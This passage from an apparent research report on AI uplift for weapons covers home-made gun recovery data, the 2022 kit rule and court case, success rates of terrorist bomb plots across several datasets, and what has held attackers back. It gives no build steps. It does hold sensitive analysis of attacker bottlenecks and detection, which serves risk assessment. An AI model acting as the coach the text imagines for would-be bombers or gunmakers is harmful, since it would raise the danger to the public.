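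Part of the increase comes from better reporting. ATF attributes the increase both to more home-made guns and to officers getting better at recognizing them, which the agency has trained them to do. Police also traced far more guns of every kind between 2014 and 2022, according to *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026). The home-made share of all traced crime guns is less sensitive to that growth, and Everytown (2026) puts it at 4 percent for 2017 through 2023.

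Conversion devices further distort the counts. North Dakota reported 17 privately made firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two, more than Washington, DC. But 980 of those 1,015 items were conversion devices, so the increase doesn't show a boom in home gunmaking.

ATF also believes that police have recovered many more home-made guns than they have submitted for tracing. The yearly counts are therefore probably too low, even though they exaggerate the growth. But Chicago's police are unlikely to have overlooked hundreds of guns without serial numbers in 2016, so most of the increase is probably real.

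It is less clear how many people built these guns. In its investigations of privately made firearms from 2017 to 2021, ATF could identify the roles of 390 traffickers, of whom 183 were makers. In Wisconsin, a man with a felony conviction was printing guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. A count of guns overstates the number of people who managed to make one, as it does for the artisans of West Africa.

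Recovered guns were not always used in violent crimes, either. ATF linked the 92,702 items in the table to about 1,692 homicide-related offenses, including attempts, and 4,106 other violent offenses, together about 6 percent of the total. Asher's figure for traced guns of all kinds is nearly 10 percent. The two figures use different categories, but the comparison provides no evidence that home-made guns are unusually likely to be involved in violence.

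### The 2022 rule and the Supreme Court

On August 24, 2022, a federal rule took effect that treated certain kits as firearms. Sellers had to put serial numbers on them, run background checks and verify that buyers were at least 21. In 2023, the total that police reported rose by less than 1 percent, the smallest increase in the series, as The Trace (2025) pointed out.

Although the total stayed flat between 2022 and 2023, the count without conversion devices dropped by about 11 percent. The exact size is uncertain, because ATF's breakdown by weapon type has fewer conversion devices for those two years than its yearly series does. In The Week's *Supreme Court upholds 'ghost gun' restrictions*, Daniel Webster, a gun-violence researcher at Johns Hopkins University, describes a "sharp decline" since the rule. A drop would help to reconcile his view with the flat federal total.

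Recoveries in California fell by more than 23 percent between 2021 and 2023, much faster than those of other crime guns, according to The Trace (2024). The federal rule doesn't explain the whole decline. California introduced strict laws of its own in 2022, and recoveries were already down that year, when the federal rule was in force for only four months. Lawsuits also contributed. Everytown reports that recoveries of guns from Polymer80, the leading kit brand, fell 43 percent from 2022 to 2024, after both litigation and regulation. The Trace also checked 12 online retailers known for kits and found at least four still selling them, probably in breach of the federal rule.

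Gun owners and a gun-rights group challenged the rule, arguing that ATF had exceeded its legal powers, as The Regulatory Review's *VanDerStok and the Ghosts of Gun Deregulation* explains. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. The majority held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 lets ATF regulate "some weapon parts kits and unfinished frames or receivers", as quoted in Smoking Gun's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*. The case was mainly about administrative law, and gun-rights groups still see an opportunity, according to Michigan Public's *Ghost guns may make a comeback, despite a Supreme Court ruling* (2025). Because the rule had stayed in force during the case, as Everytown Law notes, the decision changed little for buyers, and comparing recoveries before and after it would be a weak test.

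ATF's yearly series ends in 2023. The agency has since released state reports covering 2025 (*Firearms Trace Data Reports*), and Asher finds that total traces fell slightly for a second year, but he doesn't separate out home-made guns. New York City has newer figures. Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that the city's police seized 304 ghost guns by August 10 in 2024, 168 by the same date in 2025 and 199 in 2026, when ghost guns were about 6 percent of all the guns they seized. The police credit enforcement, lawsuits and new laws for the fall since 2024, but they are still finding more printed guns. Some makers may be switching from kits to printers, although the figures don't show whether the people printing guns are the same ones who used kits.

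### Did easier assembly make the difference?

Comparing gun kits with files for printed guns helps test whether instructions achieve little and attackers mainly need help with the physical work. Bomb manuals are a worse comparison for the kits, because far more people want a gun than want a bomb. Kits and printed guns appealed to some of the same buyers in the same country, and neither a kit nor a file required a background check before 2022. The files were also free. Yet Los Angeles police recovered 1,921 ghost guns in 2021 alone, nearly six times the number of printed guns that the 20 cities in Everytown's data recovered in 2024.

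The legal gap therefore cannot fully explain why kits were popular, since printed guns benefited from it too. Kits also saved buyers much of the work of making parts, which probably mattered a great deal. Dynamite offered a similar advantage in the late 1800s, because it spared bombers the job of making an explosive. Benda and Doctor cite the historian Audrey Cronin's account, in which dynamite became a favorite weapon of anarchists and revolutionaries because it was cheap, portable and easy to buy. Dynamite alone did not cause the bombings, since the bombers also had a political movement behind them.

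The 2022 rule complicates this argument because it made kits harder to buy anonymously but no harder to assemble. If it caused much of the later fall, many customers had chosen kits because nobody checked who they were. Figures for juveniles, who cannot legally buy a handgun in a shop, suggest the same thing. Police found 1,118 home-made guns with juveniles in the five years to 2021 and 2,397 in the next two years. Kits probably spread because they avoided identity checks and also made guns easier to build, but the American figures can't show how much each contributed.

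Price matters too. Someone who wants to print a single gun has to buy a printer first, whereas a kit buyer pays only for the gun. The Small Arms Survey paper notes that milling machines remain more expensive than printers and that authorities have reported fewer cases of their illicit use. But printers became cheaper while printed designs were improving, so either change could explain the rise in printed guns.

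The improvement in designs is the strongest evidence that instructions matter, because someone who understands guns well can put that knowledge into a file that others can build from more easily. The slow uptake after 2013 is good evidence that early, crude instructions did not arm many people, but it is much weaker evidence about instructions that experienced makers have refined for ten years.

### Online coaching

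Unlike a manual, an online community can also answer questions when a step goes wrong. The Small Arms Survey paper says that sharing information and expertise online has helped spread gunmaking skills around the world, but it does not measure how much difference this help makes.

People were sharing weapon instructions online before gun printing. In August 1996, according to the Department of Justice, a member of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, asked for bomb-making instructions and received an answer the next day. Another member complained that a recipe from the group had nearly blown his arms off. These are only two exchanges, but they show that a beginner could get personal answers online about 25 years before ChatGPT, and that the instructions could be dangerously bad.

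A chatbot may be a better coach than that newsgroup because it replies at once and will answer the same question ten times without mocking anyone. A modern gun-printing forum may be better still, since an adviser there may have built the same design and remember what went wrong. How far the history of printed guns applies to AI depends partly on why recoveries rose after 2020. If coaching turned many failed attempts into working guns, a chatbot could plausibly do the same for people who avoid forums. It would add much less if the rise came from cheaper printers.

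The city counts can't separate these explanations because they don't record how the makers learned. A researcher might be able to separate them with court records, by comparing how often defendants had a working gun when police arrived, depending on whether they had received personal advice or had only the design files. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that people who sought advice may already have been more determined.

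## How often do improvised bomb plots succeed, and how deadly are they?

About 4 to 15 percent of known terrorist bomb plots succeed, depending on the period, the country and how researchers define success. Police stop most of the others. The few that succeed include some of the deadliest attacks in recent European history.

### Foiled plots and failed plots

A plot is foiled when other people, usually the police, stop it, and it fails when the attackers make mistakes or their weapons don't work. Better technical advice from AI might help a plot that would otherwise have failed, but it wouldn't stop an informant from reporting the plot.

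Researchers working with START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, sorted 121 American plots from 1993 to 2017 in this way for *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017). They also collected 314 plots in allied countries, but their detailed results are for the American ones. One plot could fall into several categories, since an attacker might set off one bomb, botch another and have a third seized by the police. A plot counted as "successful" if the attackers carried out the violent act they had planned, whether or not anyone died.

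By that definition, 15 plots succeeded completely and ten succeeded in part. Police or others wholly or partly foiled 82 percent of the plots. Only 16 plots involved a failure by the plotters, and six of those failed completely without any intervention.

Most of the plotters never got far enough to make a serious mistake, so six out of 121 is weak evidence that they were competent. START knew the stage of discovery for 114 plots. In 61 of them, the authorities found out while the plotters were still discussing their aims. The authorities ended 13 plots at that point and another 21 when the plotters tried to get weapons or other means of attack. Nobody knows how many of these people could have built a working bomb.

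The same figures give a rough idea of what happened when nobody intervened. If others foiled 82 percent of the 121 plots, about 22 remained. Fifteen of those succeeded completely, one succeeded in part and six failed, a success rate of about two thirds. That rate covers every kind of weapon. Almost half of the plots involved explosives and almost a third were armed assaults. The rate for bombs alone was probably lower, because START found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones.

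### Forty bomb plots in Europe

Simcox (2017) counted 142 reported plots in Europe between January 2014 and May 2017 in *European Islamist Plots and Attacks Since 2014*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Explosives featured in 40 of them (28 percent), more than any other weapon. Six of the 40 (15 percent) caused deaths or injuries. Those six killed 189 people, an average of more than 30 per plot, and injured about 808.

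Six of the 40 plots, or 15 percent, caused casualties. That count includes any plots that police ended before there was a bomb to test, so it could understate how often a finished home-made bomb hurts someone. Simcox doesn't report how many of the groups had finished one. If police arrested 30 groups before they had a bomb and the other ten all finished one, 60 percent of the groups with a bomb caused casualties. If police arrested only ten groups that early, the figure would be 20 percent.

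Casualties are also an imperfect sign of whether a bomb worked. In September 2017 a device on a London Underground train partly malfunctioned but still injured at least 29 people (Simcox 2017, *Why Britain Is the Perfect Terror Target*). The measure Simcox had used earlier that year would count this device as a success, but not a bomb that exploded as intended on an empty street.

### What happened when nobody intervened

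Other datasets separate failures from police interventions more cleanly. *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (Jordan, 2012) covers 85 incidents, about two thirds of which involved explosives. Police disrupted 63, another 19 failed, and the attackers carried out three: the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the murder of the Dutch film director Theo van Gogh the same year, and the London bombings of 2005. Two of those three were bombings, so about 4 percent of the roughly 57 bomb incidents succeeded.

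Benda and Doctor collected 110 American federal cases, all concerning improvised bombs. Police and intelligence agencies foiled 80 percent of the plots, about 11 percent succeeded, and roughly 9 percent failed for technical or operational reasons. In about 35 percent of the cases, the defendants had acquired materials but had not got far enough for the researchers to tell how they meant to deliver a bomb.

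The newest European figures, which cover terrorists of every ideology, come from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). It records 22 completed, 20 foiled and three failed attacks in 2025. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) gives 34 completed, 19 foiled and five failed for 2024.

| Source | Coverage | Total | Foiled | Failed | Succeeded | Success when not foiled |
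|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | Western Europe, 2001–2010, all weapons | 85 | 63 | 19 | 3 | 14% |
| Benda and Doctor | United States, 2009–2024, bombs only | 110 | About 88 | About 10 | About 12 | About 55% |
| START | United States, 1993–2017, all weapons | 121 | About 99, some only partly | 6 | 15, plus 1 partly | About 68% |
| Europol | European Union, 2024, all weapons | 58 | 19 | 5 | 34 | 87% |
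| Europol | European Union, 2025, all weapons | 45 | 20 | 3 | 22 | 88% |

The last column shows successes as a share of the plots that nobody foiled. The figures range from 14 to 88 percent, probably in large part because definitions and weapons differ rather than because some attackers were more skilled. Jordan classed the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament as a failure because the victim survived, whereas START would presumably have called it a success. Left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out half of the attacks that Europol counted as completed in 2025. Almost all of these attacks were in Italy, and they mainly targeted buildings and vehicles and hurt nobody.

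Whether the explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas was a successful attack depends on how success is defined. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, includes it in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026). The review counts an attack as successful if the attacker uses or tries to use a weapon, even if nobody is injured, so Livelsberger succeeded. He would also have succeeded by Simcox's standard, because the blast injured people. By Jordan's standard, the answer would depend on what Livelsberger was trying to achieve.

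Benda and Doctor's row is the most useful one for bombs. About 22 of their cases escaped intervention, and about 12 of those, or 55 percent, succeeded. That is a fair estimate for the whole group only if the people whom police stopped would have succeeded as often as the people they missed. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 11 percent, if none of the 88 foiled plots would have succeeded, to 91 percent, if all of them would have.

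The 55 percent figure may be too high, because many of the foiled plotters had only collected materials, and some might have given up or lacked the skill to finish. But police don't catch only the least able plotters. In Simcox's data, 30 of the 142 plots involved at least one person with terrorist training or combat experience abroad. Only five of those 30 (17 percent) caused casualties, compared with nearly a third of the rest. One likely explanation is that intelligence agencies were watching people who had been to Syria. If so, the foiled plots include some capable bombers, and the remaining attackers look less capable than the whole group was.

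Most claims about AI uplift concern people acting alone, and the evidence on how often they succeed is contradictory. In START's data, 63 percent of the attackers it classed as lone wolves or possible lone wolves had some success. In Jordan's data, none of the 15 lone-wolf incidents succeeded. Nine failed, four of them by one man in Italy, Domenico Quaranta, and police disrupted the other six.

American attackers can get guns more easily, and START's definition of success is looser. These two differences may be enough to explain the gap. The 2025 European figures are consistent with the idea that weapon choice matters. Lone actors completed 12 attacks, nine with blades and one each with a gun, a vehicle and an incendiary device. None used an explosive bomb, although bombings made up 11 of the 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks that year.

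### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

Simcox's average of more than 30 deaths is a poor guide to how many people a successful bomb plot usually kills. One of the six plots was the November 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. The attackers used guns and bombs, and killed most of the victims with guns. Simcox appears to count all 130 deaths under both weapons. His totals for explosives, guns and vehicles add up to 456 deaths, but all 142 plots killed about 327 people.

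The five bomb plots other than Paris killed 59 people, or about 12 each. Most of those deaths came from two bombings, Brussels in 2016 (32 deaths) and Manchester in 2017 (22 deaths), while the other three plots killed about five people combined. The average is therefore about 32 deaths per plot across all six plots, 12 without Paris, and two without Paris, Brussels and Manchester.

Deaths in Jordan's data are even more concentrated. Two of the 85 incidents, the attacks in Madrid and London, account for nearly all of them. Those two killed 243 of the 244 people who died in the three attacks he classed as executed. In Simcox's data, the five plots that caused casualties and involved trained or experienced members killed 178 people, more than half of the total for all 142 plots.

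Most completed attacks kill nobody. The 22 that Europol recorded in 2025 caused six deaths, so at least 16 killed no one. In the United States, Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 plots and attacks that year, 27 percent more than in 2024, while deaths roughly quadrupled to 50. Fourteen of the 50 died when a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on New Year's Day.

The average death toll over a few years depends heavily on whether the period includes an attack on the scale of Madrid. Jordan counted three executed jihadist attacks in Western Europe from 2001 to 2005 and none from 2006 to 2010, although the number of incidents hardly changed. Anyone using only the later period as a baseline would have concluded that jihadist bomb plots there were almost harmless. Changes in yearly deaths are therefore weak evidence about whether attackers are getting better at making bombs.

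### Ordinary criminal bombings

Terrorists are responsible for only a small part of all bombings. *Risks to emergency medical responders at terrorist incidents*, a review of the medical literature, cites federal data on 36,110 bombing incidents in the United States from 1983 through 2002, in which 5,931 people were injured and 699 killed. That is one death for every 52 bombings and one injury for every six. If the death toll includes the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, that one attack accounts for nearly a quarter of it.

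Many criminals who set off a bomb may want to destroy property or frighten someone, which a bomb can do without hurting anybody, so this low death rate doesn't mean that the bombs usually failed. The gap between one death per 52 bombings and Simcox's 30 deaths per casualty-causing plot also doesn't show that terrorists build better bombs, because Simcox's average leaves out every plot that hurt nobody, and terrorists often target crowds.

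ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* lists 254 bombings, which it defines as explosions that someone caused criminally to do damage or harm. Improvised bombs accounted for 92 of them, and 131 involved other explosives, a category that includes fireworks and military and commercial products. The report's totals of 38 deaths and 117 injuries can't provide a death rate for bombings because they cover all 702 explosions that year, including accidents.

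The same report lists 690 recoveries of improvised bombs, more than seven for every one that exploded in a bombing. That ratio is not a failure rate, because police may have found some of the recovered bombs before anyone tried to use them, for instance in a house search.

Even the direction and size of the trend are uncertain. ATF says bombings fell 15 percent from 2024, but its *2024 Explosives Incident Report* gives a total of 353 for that year, which would make the fall 28 percent. ATF warns that investigators sometimes reclassify incidents later, which may explain the difference. State and local police also report to ATF voluntarily, so the total can change because they report more or fewer of the incidents they handle.

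### Bombs compared with guns, vehicles and knives

Simcox's data allow a comparison between weapons in the same countries and years:

| Weapon | Plots | Plots with casualties | Deaths | Deaths without the largest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 40 | 6 (15%) | 189 | 59, without Paris |
| Guns | 32 | 12 (38%) | 158 | 28, without Paris |
| Vehicles | 6 | 6 (100%) | 109 | 23, without Nice |
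| Knives and other blades | 35 | 19 (54%) | About 3, when used alone | No figure |

Bomb plots were the least likely to hurt anyone. Plots with guns were more than twice as likely to cause casualties, and plots with blades more than three times as likely, although attacks with blades alone killed very few people. Bombs and guns both averaged just under five deaths per plot, including foiled plots. Excluding the Paris attacks from both categories, the averages were 1.5 for bombs and 0.9 for guns, but the higher average for bombs depends on the Brussels and Manchester attacks.

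Vehicles look far worse than either. All six vehicle plots succeeded, killing 18 people each on average, and the truck attack in Nice in July 2016 alone killed 86. Police have little to discover beforehand, since an attacker may need only a car. But the true success rate is probably lower than 100 percent, because a plotter arrested early may not have chosen a weapon yet, and his plot then isn't counted as a vehicle plot. At least 29 of the 142 plots don't fall under any of the four weapons in the table, and the true rate can't be determined from these data.

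The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if a given attacker changed weapons. People who choose bombs may be more ambitious, work in larger groups and prepare for longer, which would give the police more chances to find them, while someone who attacks with a kitchen knife may have decided to do it that morning. Some of the difference between 15 and 54 percent may therefore come from the attackers rather than their weapons.

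Some attackers change weapons when a bomb fails. In August 2017, a group in Spain accidentally blew up its own bomb factory, and the next day it carried out deadly vehicle attacks in Barcelona and Cambrils. Simcox thinks the explosion prevented an even worse attack. In New Orleans, according to Benda and Doctor, the attacker had intended to use bombs along with his truck. Police found several bombs afterwards, but all 14 victims died in the truck attack. A dataset that records this as one successful attack involving explosives wrongly attributes those deaths to the bombs.

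Mass shooters have had similar failures. At Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, two students planted bombs in the cafeteria that didn't go off as planned, then shot dead 12 students and a teacher. Researchers don't seem to have counted how often this happens, and the usual categories would hide it. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2022), in a brief on school shootings, reserves "failed" and "foiled" for mass shootings and plots in which no victim was hurt, so a shooter whose bombs failed but who shot people would not be counted as a failure. Counting such cases would measure how often amateurs' bombs work more directly than the plot lists do, because many of these shooters would have built their bombs without help and reached the target before anyone stopped them.

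Attackers without a working bomb often use another weapon, so uplift should be measured against the harm that weapon would have caused. If better advice had made the New Orleans bombs work, the extra harm would have been whatever they added to the 14 deaths the attack caused without them. The difference could be much larger for an attacker who would otherwise have used only a knife.

Bombs have also become less common in the plots that researchers record. They featured in about two thirds of the incidents from 2001 to 2010 that Jordan counted, 28 percent of the plots from 2014 to 2017 that Simcox counted and 24 percent of the attacks in Europol's 2025 figures, although those include terrorists of every kind. Of the incidents in the United States in 2025 that Zoschak and Keneally counted, 69 percent involved guns and 23 percent involved explosives.

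### What the plot lists leave out

All these rates depend on which plots researchers hear about. Both START and Jordan relied on public sources, and START acknowledges that intelligence agencies know of plots that it doesn't. If agencies quietly break up a group by deporting its members or charging them with other crimes, the plot may never reach a dataset. Omitting these foiled plots makes attackers look more successful than they are.

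Benda and Doctor's sample has another gap because it includes only cases that led to a federal charge. Prosecutors can't charge a bomber who dies in his own attack, so some suicide bombings will be missing, as will unsolved bombings. These omissions have the opposite effect, making bombers look less successful.

Undercover operations also lower the apparent success rate. In 12 of START's plots, the authorities knew of the plan from the beginning but let it run until the suspect tried to carry it out. In most of these, undercover officers supplied a fake bomb or other disabled weapons. In a well-known case in Portland, Oregon, in November 2010, a man tried to set off what he thought was a car bomb at a Christmas tree lighting. Such a case counts as a foiled bomb plot although there was never a real bomb. Critics argue that some of these suspects would not have plotted anything without the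 officers' encouragement. Others might have found a real accomplice. Either way, the case doesn't show whether the suspect could have built a bomb himself.

The share of incidents that reach the point of an attack also depends on which threats researchers count as plots. Zoschak and Keneally left out an estimated 100 to 500 threats of shootings or bombings at American schools because they knew too little about the motives, though they note that some may have qualified. They counted 39 attacks and 35 plots, so 53 percent of their incidents reached the point of an attack. Counting all of those threats as plots would have lowered the figure to between 7 and 22 percent.

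Plans that people abandon are the hardest to count. Saajid Badat was supposed to blow up a transatlantic flight in the same al-Qaeda operation as Richard Reid, who tried to bomb one in December 2001. Badat backed out and broke off contact with the group but kept the explosives at home, and British police arrested him two years later. Jordan codes the plot as disrupted. Under START's definitions, a change of intention counts as a failure, so START could have classed it differently. If Badat had thrown the explosives away and kept quiet, the plot might not have appeared in either dataset.

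Most people who give up presumably do so much earlier than Badat and leave far fewer traces. Someone who reads about bombs for a month, gets stuck and loses interest has not committed an attack and may not have committed a crime. If there were ten such people for every case in Benda and Doctor's data, the success rate would be about 1 percent instead of 11. They are also among those a patient adviser might help most, and no plot dataset can show how many of them there are.

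## What has stopped attackers from building better weapons?

Six obstacles could plausibly have kept past attackers from building better weapons. Few people may have wanted such weapons, and those who did may have lacked written instructions, practical skill, materials, secrecy or an organization to help them. The evidence is strongest for intent and secrecy and weakest for written instructions. The obstacles also overlap. For example, a bomber who practices to gain skill is harder to keep secret, because neighbors may notice.

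### Intent

Almost any adult can get a kitchen knife, and most can drive, yet Simcox counted only 35 Islamist plots involving blades and six involving vehicles in Europe in more than three years. A lack of skills or materials can't explain numbers that low. Very few people want to kill strangers, and that presumably also limits bombings, which take more patience.

Some attackers don't want a deadlier weapon. The left-wing and anarchist attackers in Europol's 2025 figures mostly damaged property, which doesn't show they were incompetent if they never meant to hurt anyone.

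For would-be shooters in the United States, a lack of intent may be nearly the only obstacle. *Jihad on Main Street* (Lohmann 2010), a Stanford honors thesis, examined 26 jihadist plots and attacks against the United States from September 2001 to December 2009. Lohmann classed seven as serious, meaning the plotters were far along in a feasible plan that would have had major consequences. Two of the seven were shootings, both involving people who already knew how to use guns. An army officer carried out the one at Fort Hood, Texas, and the men behind the other had long experience of armed robbery. Lohmann concluded that the critical point for a would-be shooter is radicalization, while for a would-be bomber it is first contact with a jihadist group.

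Lack of intent explains much less about why people fail once they have decided to build a bomb. Only about 12 of Benda and Doctor's 110 bomb cases succeeded, so something else stopped the rest.

Intent can also depend on the other obstacles. Someone who gets stuck may lose interest, though patient help might have kept him going. Technical advice alone doesn't make a person want to kill, but encouragement from the same adviser might.

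### Written knowledge

Bomb manuals were easy to buy long before most people were online, and there is little evidence that they increased the number of attacks. The internet brought instructions into far more homes, but the political scientist David Benson found in *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism* (2014) that completed attacks across international borders had not increased as internet access spread.

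According to *The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey 2014), Benson listed al-Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011 and found that the number of people killed and wounded fell steeply after the 1998 embassy bombings in Kenya and Tanzania and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Benson attributes most of the drop to the loss of al-Qaeda's safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, where recruits could train in person. After 2005, local organizations carried out almost all of al-Qaeda's successful attacks. Some of these groups operated in countries such as Mali and Niger, where fewer than 3 percent of people used the internet.

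This is good evidence that online instructions did not produce a wave of international terrorism, but weaker evidence that they helped nobody. Policing and military pressure increased over the same years, and Benson thinks governments gained at least as much from the internet as terrorists did. Instructions could therefore have made attackers more capable while surveillance made them easier to catch, leaving the total unchanged. His count also leaves out lone domestic attackers, who probably depend most on written instructions.

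*Communications Technology and Terrorism*, a larger comparison covering 199 countries from 1970 to 2014, complicates Benson's conclusion. It finds that terrorism peaks at intermediate levels of communications technology, a pattern that anyone looking only for a steady rise or fall could miss. But the technology includes newspapers, radio and television, which help groups recruit and coordinate, so the finding doesn't show that instructions increased terrorism.

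Al-Qaeda itself made little use of the internet for teaching. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, found a vast amount of training literature on jihadist websites but few organized efforts to train anyone through it. She described the internet as a "resource bank" that sympathizers mostly ran and used themselves, rather than a virtual training camp. Stenersen (2013), in *Bomb-making for beginners*, studied online courses in which jihadists tried to teach bomb-making. The courses attracted wide interest but few active participants, which suggests that the size of a course's audience is a poor measure of the danger.

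Attackers who do learn online often also have help offline. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, a study of people convicted of terrorism in Britain, finds that those who met other extremists in person were more likely to have learned online than those who didn't. People who planned unarmed assaults were less likely to have learned online, presumably because they had little to look up. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* describes 231 people who used the internet heavily to research their plans, and finds little reason to think online contact was replacing meetings in person.

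A lack of *accurate* instructions may still have stopped some people. The first printable gun designs were crude, and at least one recipe that circulated on Usenet in the 1990s was dangerously wrong. A beginner who follows bad instructions may decide the project is too hard. Nobody has counted these people, so the main evidence against written knowledge as a bottleneck is that attacks did not surge when instructions spread.

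### Practical skill

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) proposed a reason why attacks did not surge. He divided what terrorists need to know into *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual can hold, and *mētis*, the practical know-how that people acquire through repeated practice. *Mētis* is close to tacit knowledge but also includes cunning and a feel for local conditions. Kenney argued that the internet spreads *techne* well but isn't much use for *mētis*, so written instructions can't replace practice.

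*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* draws on Kenney's five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. Kenney compares two British plots. In 2005, men he describes as petty criminals bombed London's transport network, killing 56 people including themselves. In 2007, medical doctors tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow and failed. The doctors were better educated, but the 2005 bombers were better at making bombs, and two of them had trained in Pakistan.

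Kenney's other cases are more about operating in a particular place. Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the September 11 hijackers, had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda first intended them to be pilots, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish flight training. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years. Most of the 2004 Madrid train bombers had lived in Spain, and several had experience in drug trafficking.

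These cases support two separate claims, one about local knowledge and one about bomb-making. The first is less relevant to weapons, and it may also be easier for an information source to fill that gap, since people can learn a fair amount about a foreign language or renting an apartment without a teacher. The second is harder to assess from a few cases. The leader of a group that tried to repeat the London attack two weeks later had also trained in Pakistan, but the group's bombs failed. Two official British reports in 2006 differed on how much help the first London group would have needed. One said the group had probably received advice from someone with experience, while the other said the work did not require a great deal of expertise.

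Lohmann's thesis covers more cases. Of her 26 plots, 18 involved bombs, and she classed five of those as serious. All five included someone who had attended a jihadist training camp, although for one of them the training was only alleged. Only two or three of the 13 less serious bomb plots included one. If camps made no difference, the chance that all five serious plots would be among the seven or eight with an attendee would be less than 1 percent.

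Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the camp group had other advantages. Its members usually had close ties to experienced jihadists, and some had access to an explosives expert. The untrained plotters also had fewer opportunities to show whether they could build a bomb, because the suspects in three of their plots received a fake one in a sting operation.

A plot could count as "serious" and still fail. None of the 18 bomb plots succeeded, and the three attacks that Lohmann lists as successful were all shootings. Two of the bombers she linked to camps, Richard Reid in 2001 and Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab in 2009, got their devices onto airliners, but neither device worked as intended. Camp training seems to have helped plots get further without making the bombs reliable.

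Lohmann describes how Bryant Neal Vinas, an American who trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan in 2008, became comfortable seeing, smelling and touching the materials during a 15-day explosives course. That comfort is hard to get from reading. She also quotes a British intelligence analyst who told Kenney that an attacker needs "someone who can help you translate the recipe into action". The important question for AI is whether that person has to be physically present, which neither Kenney nor Lohmann could test.

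Self-taught bombers are the main evidence that attackers don't need a teacher. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, mailed or planted 16 bombs between 1978 and 1995, killing three people. Anders Behring Breivik had no known training in explosives when he built the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. There is no firm evidence that either of the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had attended a training camp. Lohmann's data end in 2009, so they don't include the Boston bombing, which would probably have been an exception to the pattern she found.

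Kaczynski's record still supports part of Kenney's argument. Kaczynski had no teacher, but he practiced for years, and his first killing came seven years after his first bomb. Enough time can apparently substitute for instruction if nobody finds the attacker. An adviser who shortened those seven years would have added far more to the danger than one who only repeated a manual. Nobody knows how many other people tried to teach themselves and failed, so these cases prove that self-teaching can work but don't show how likely it is to.

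### Materials

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a lack of materials stopping people who already have the information. The evidence for ordinary bombs is more mixed. Faisal Shahzad had weeks of training in Pakistan, yet his car bomb failed in Times Square in May 2010. He had apparently settled for unsuitable ingredients because suitable ones were hard to buy. If so, restrictions on sales may have made his attack fail despite his training and intent.

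The European Union has some of the broadest controls. Its first common rules on chemicals used to make explosives applied from September 2014, and stricter ones replaced them in February 2021. Members of the public can't buy the most dangerous products above set concentrations without a licence from their country. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

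The attacks in Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 are the obvious evidence against these controls. Both used home-made explosives after the first rules took effect, and together they killed 54 people. The rules didn't stop every capable group, although the stricter version was not yet in force.

Bombs also appear to have become less common in European plots. Controls on ingredients could have contributed, but so could the Islamic State's calls for followers to use knives and vehicles. A useful test would compare countries that adopted the controls at different speeds, but successful bombings are so rare that even a large effect might not show up.

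A 2018 study by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared several ways of controlling retail sales of bomb ingredients, including bans, licenses and registers of buyers, with voluntary measures by shops. The study was for the Department of Homeland Security. Its committee relied largely on qualitative judgment because there was little data on how many attacks such controls prevent, and it called for more detailed analysis before the government chose among them. That caution seems right, because a control that looks effective may only push bombers toward a different ingredient, and it also burdens farmers and hobbyists.

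Many plotters acquire something, including some in Benda and Doctor's data whose plans were still at an early stage. But they may not have had everything they needed, and in some cases the seller may have been an undercover officer.

Controls on sales may help as much by exposing buyers as by turning them away. A shopkeeper who reports a suspicious purchase can start an investigation even if the sale goes through. Advice can't supply a restricted product, though it might help an attacker make fewer mistakes with what he can get.

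### Secrecy

Police foil most known bomb plots, which makes detection the best documented obstacle. It also makes the other obstacles worse. Kenney points out that militants need practice to become competent, but practice exposes them to surveillance. Some trainers don't let students fire a weapon or detonate a bomb until the last day of a course. This protects the camp but leaves the students with little experience, and inexperienced people make mistakes that police notice.

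European authorities have stopped a larger share of jihadist plots involving minors than of plots by adults alone. In the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland, 94 jihadist plots and attacks came to light between January 2022 and March 2025. Thirty-one involved someone under 18. Authorities stopped 30 of those and arrested 44 minors, the youngest of whom was 12. In the remaining case, a 15-year-old stabbed a Jewish man in Zurich in March 2024. Authorities stopped 43 of the 63 plots by adults alone, or 68 percent.

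Many of the minors gave themselves away online. Investigators got their lead from a suspect's online activity, such as sharing propaganda or discussing an attack, in 21 of the 30 stopped plots involving minors (70 percent) and 18 of the 43 by adults alone (42 percent). This gap does not necessarily show that adults were more cautious, because the source of the lead is not public for eight of the minors' plots and 21 of the adults'. Where it is known, online activity exposed 21 of 22 plots involving minors and 18 of 22 by adults. Adults may be the subject of more secret investigations.

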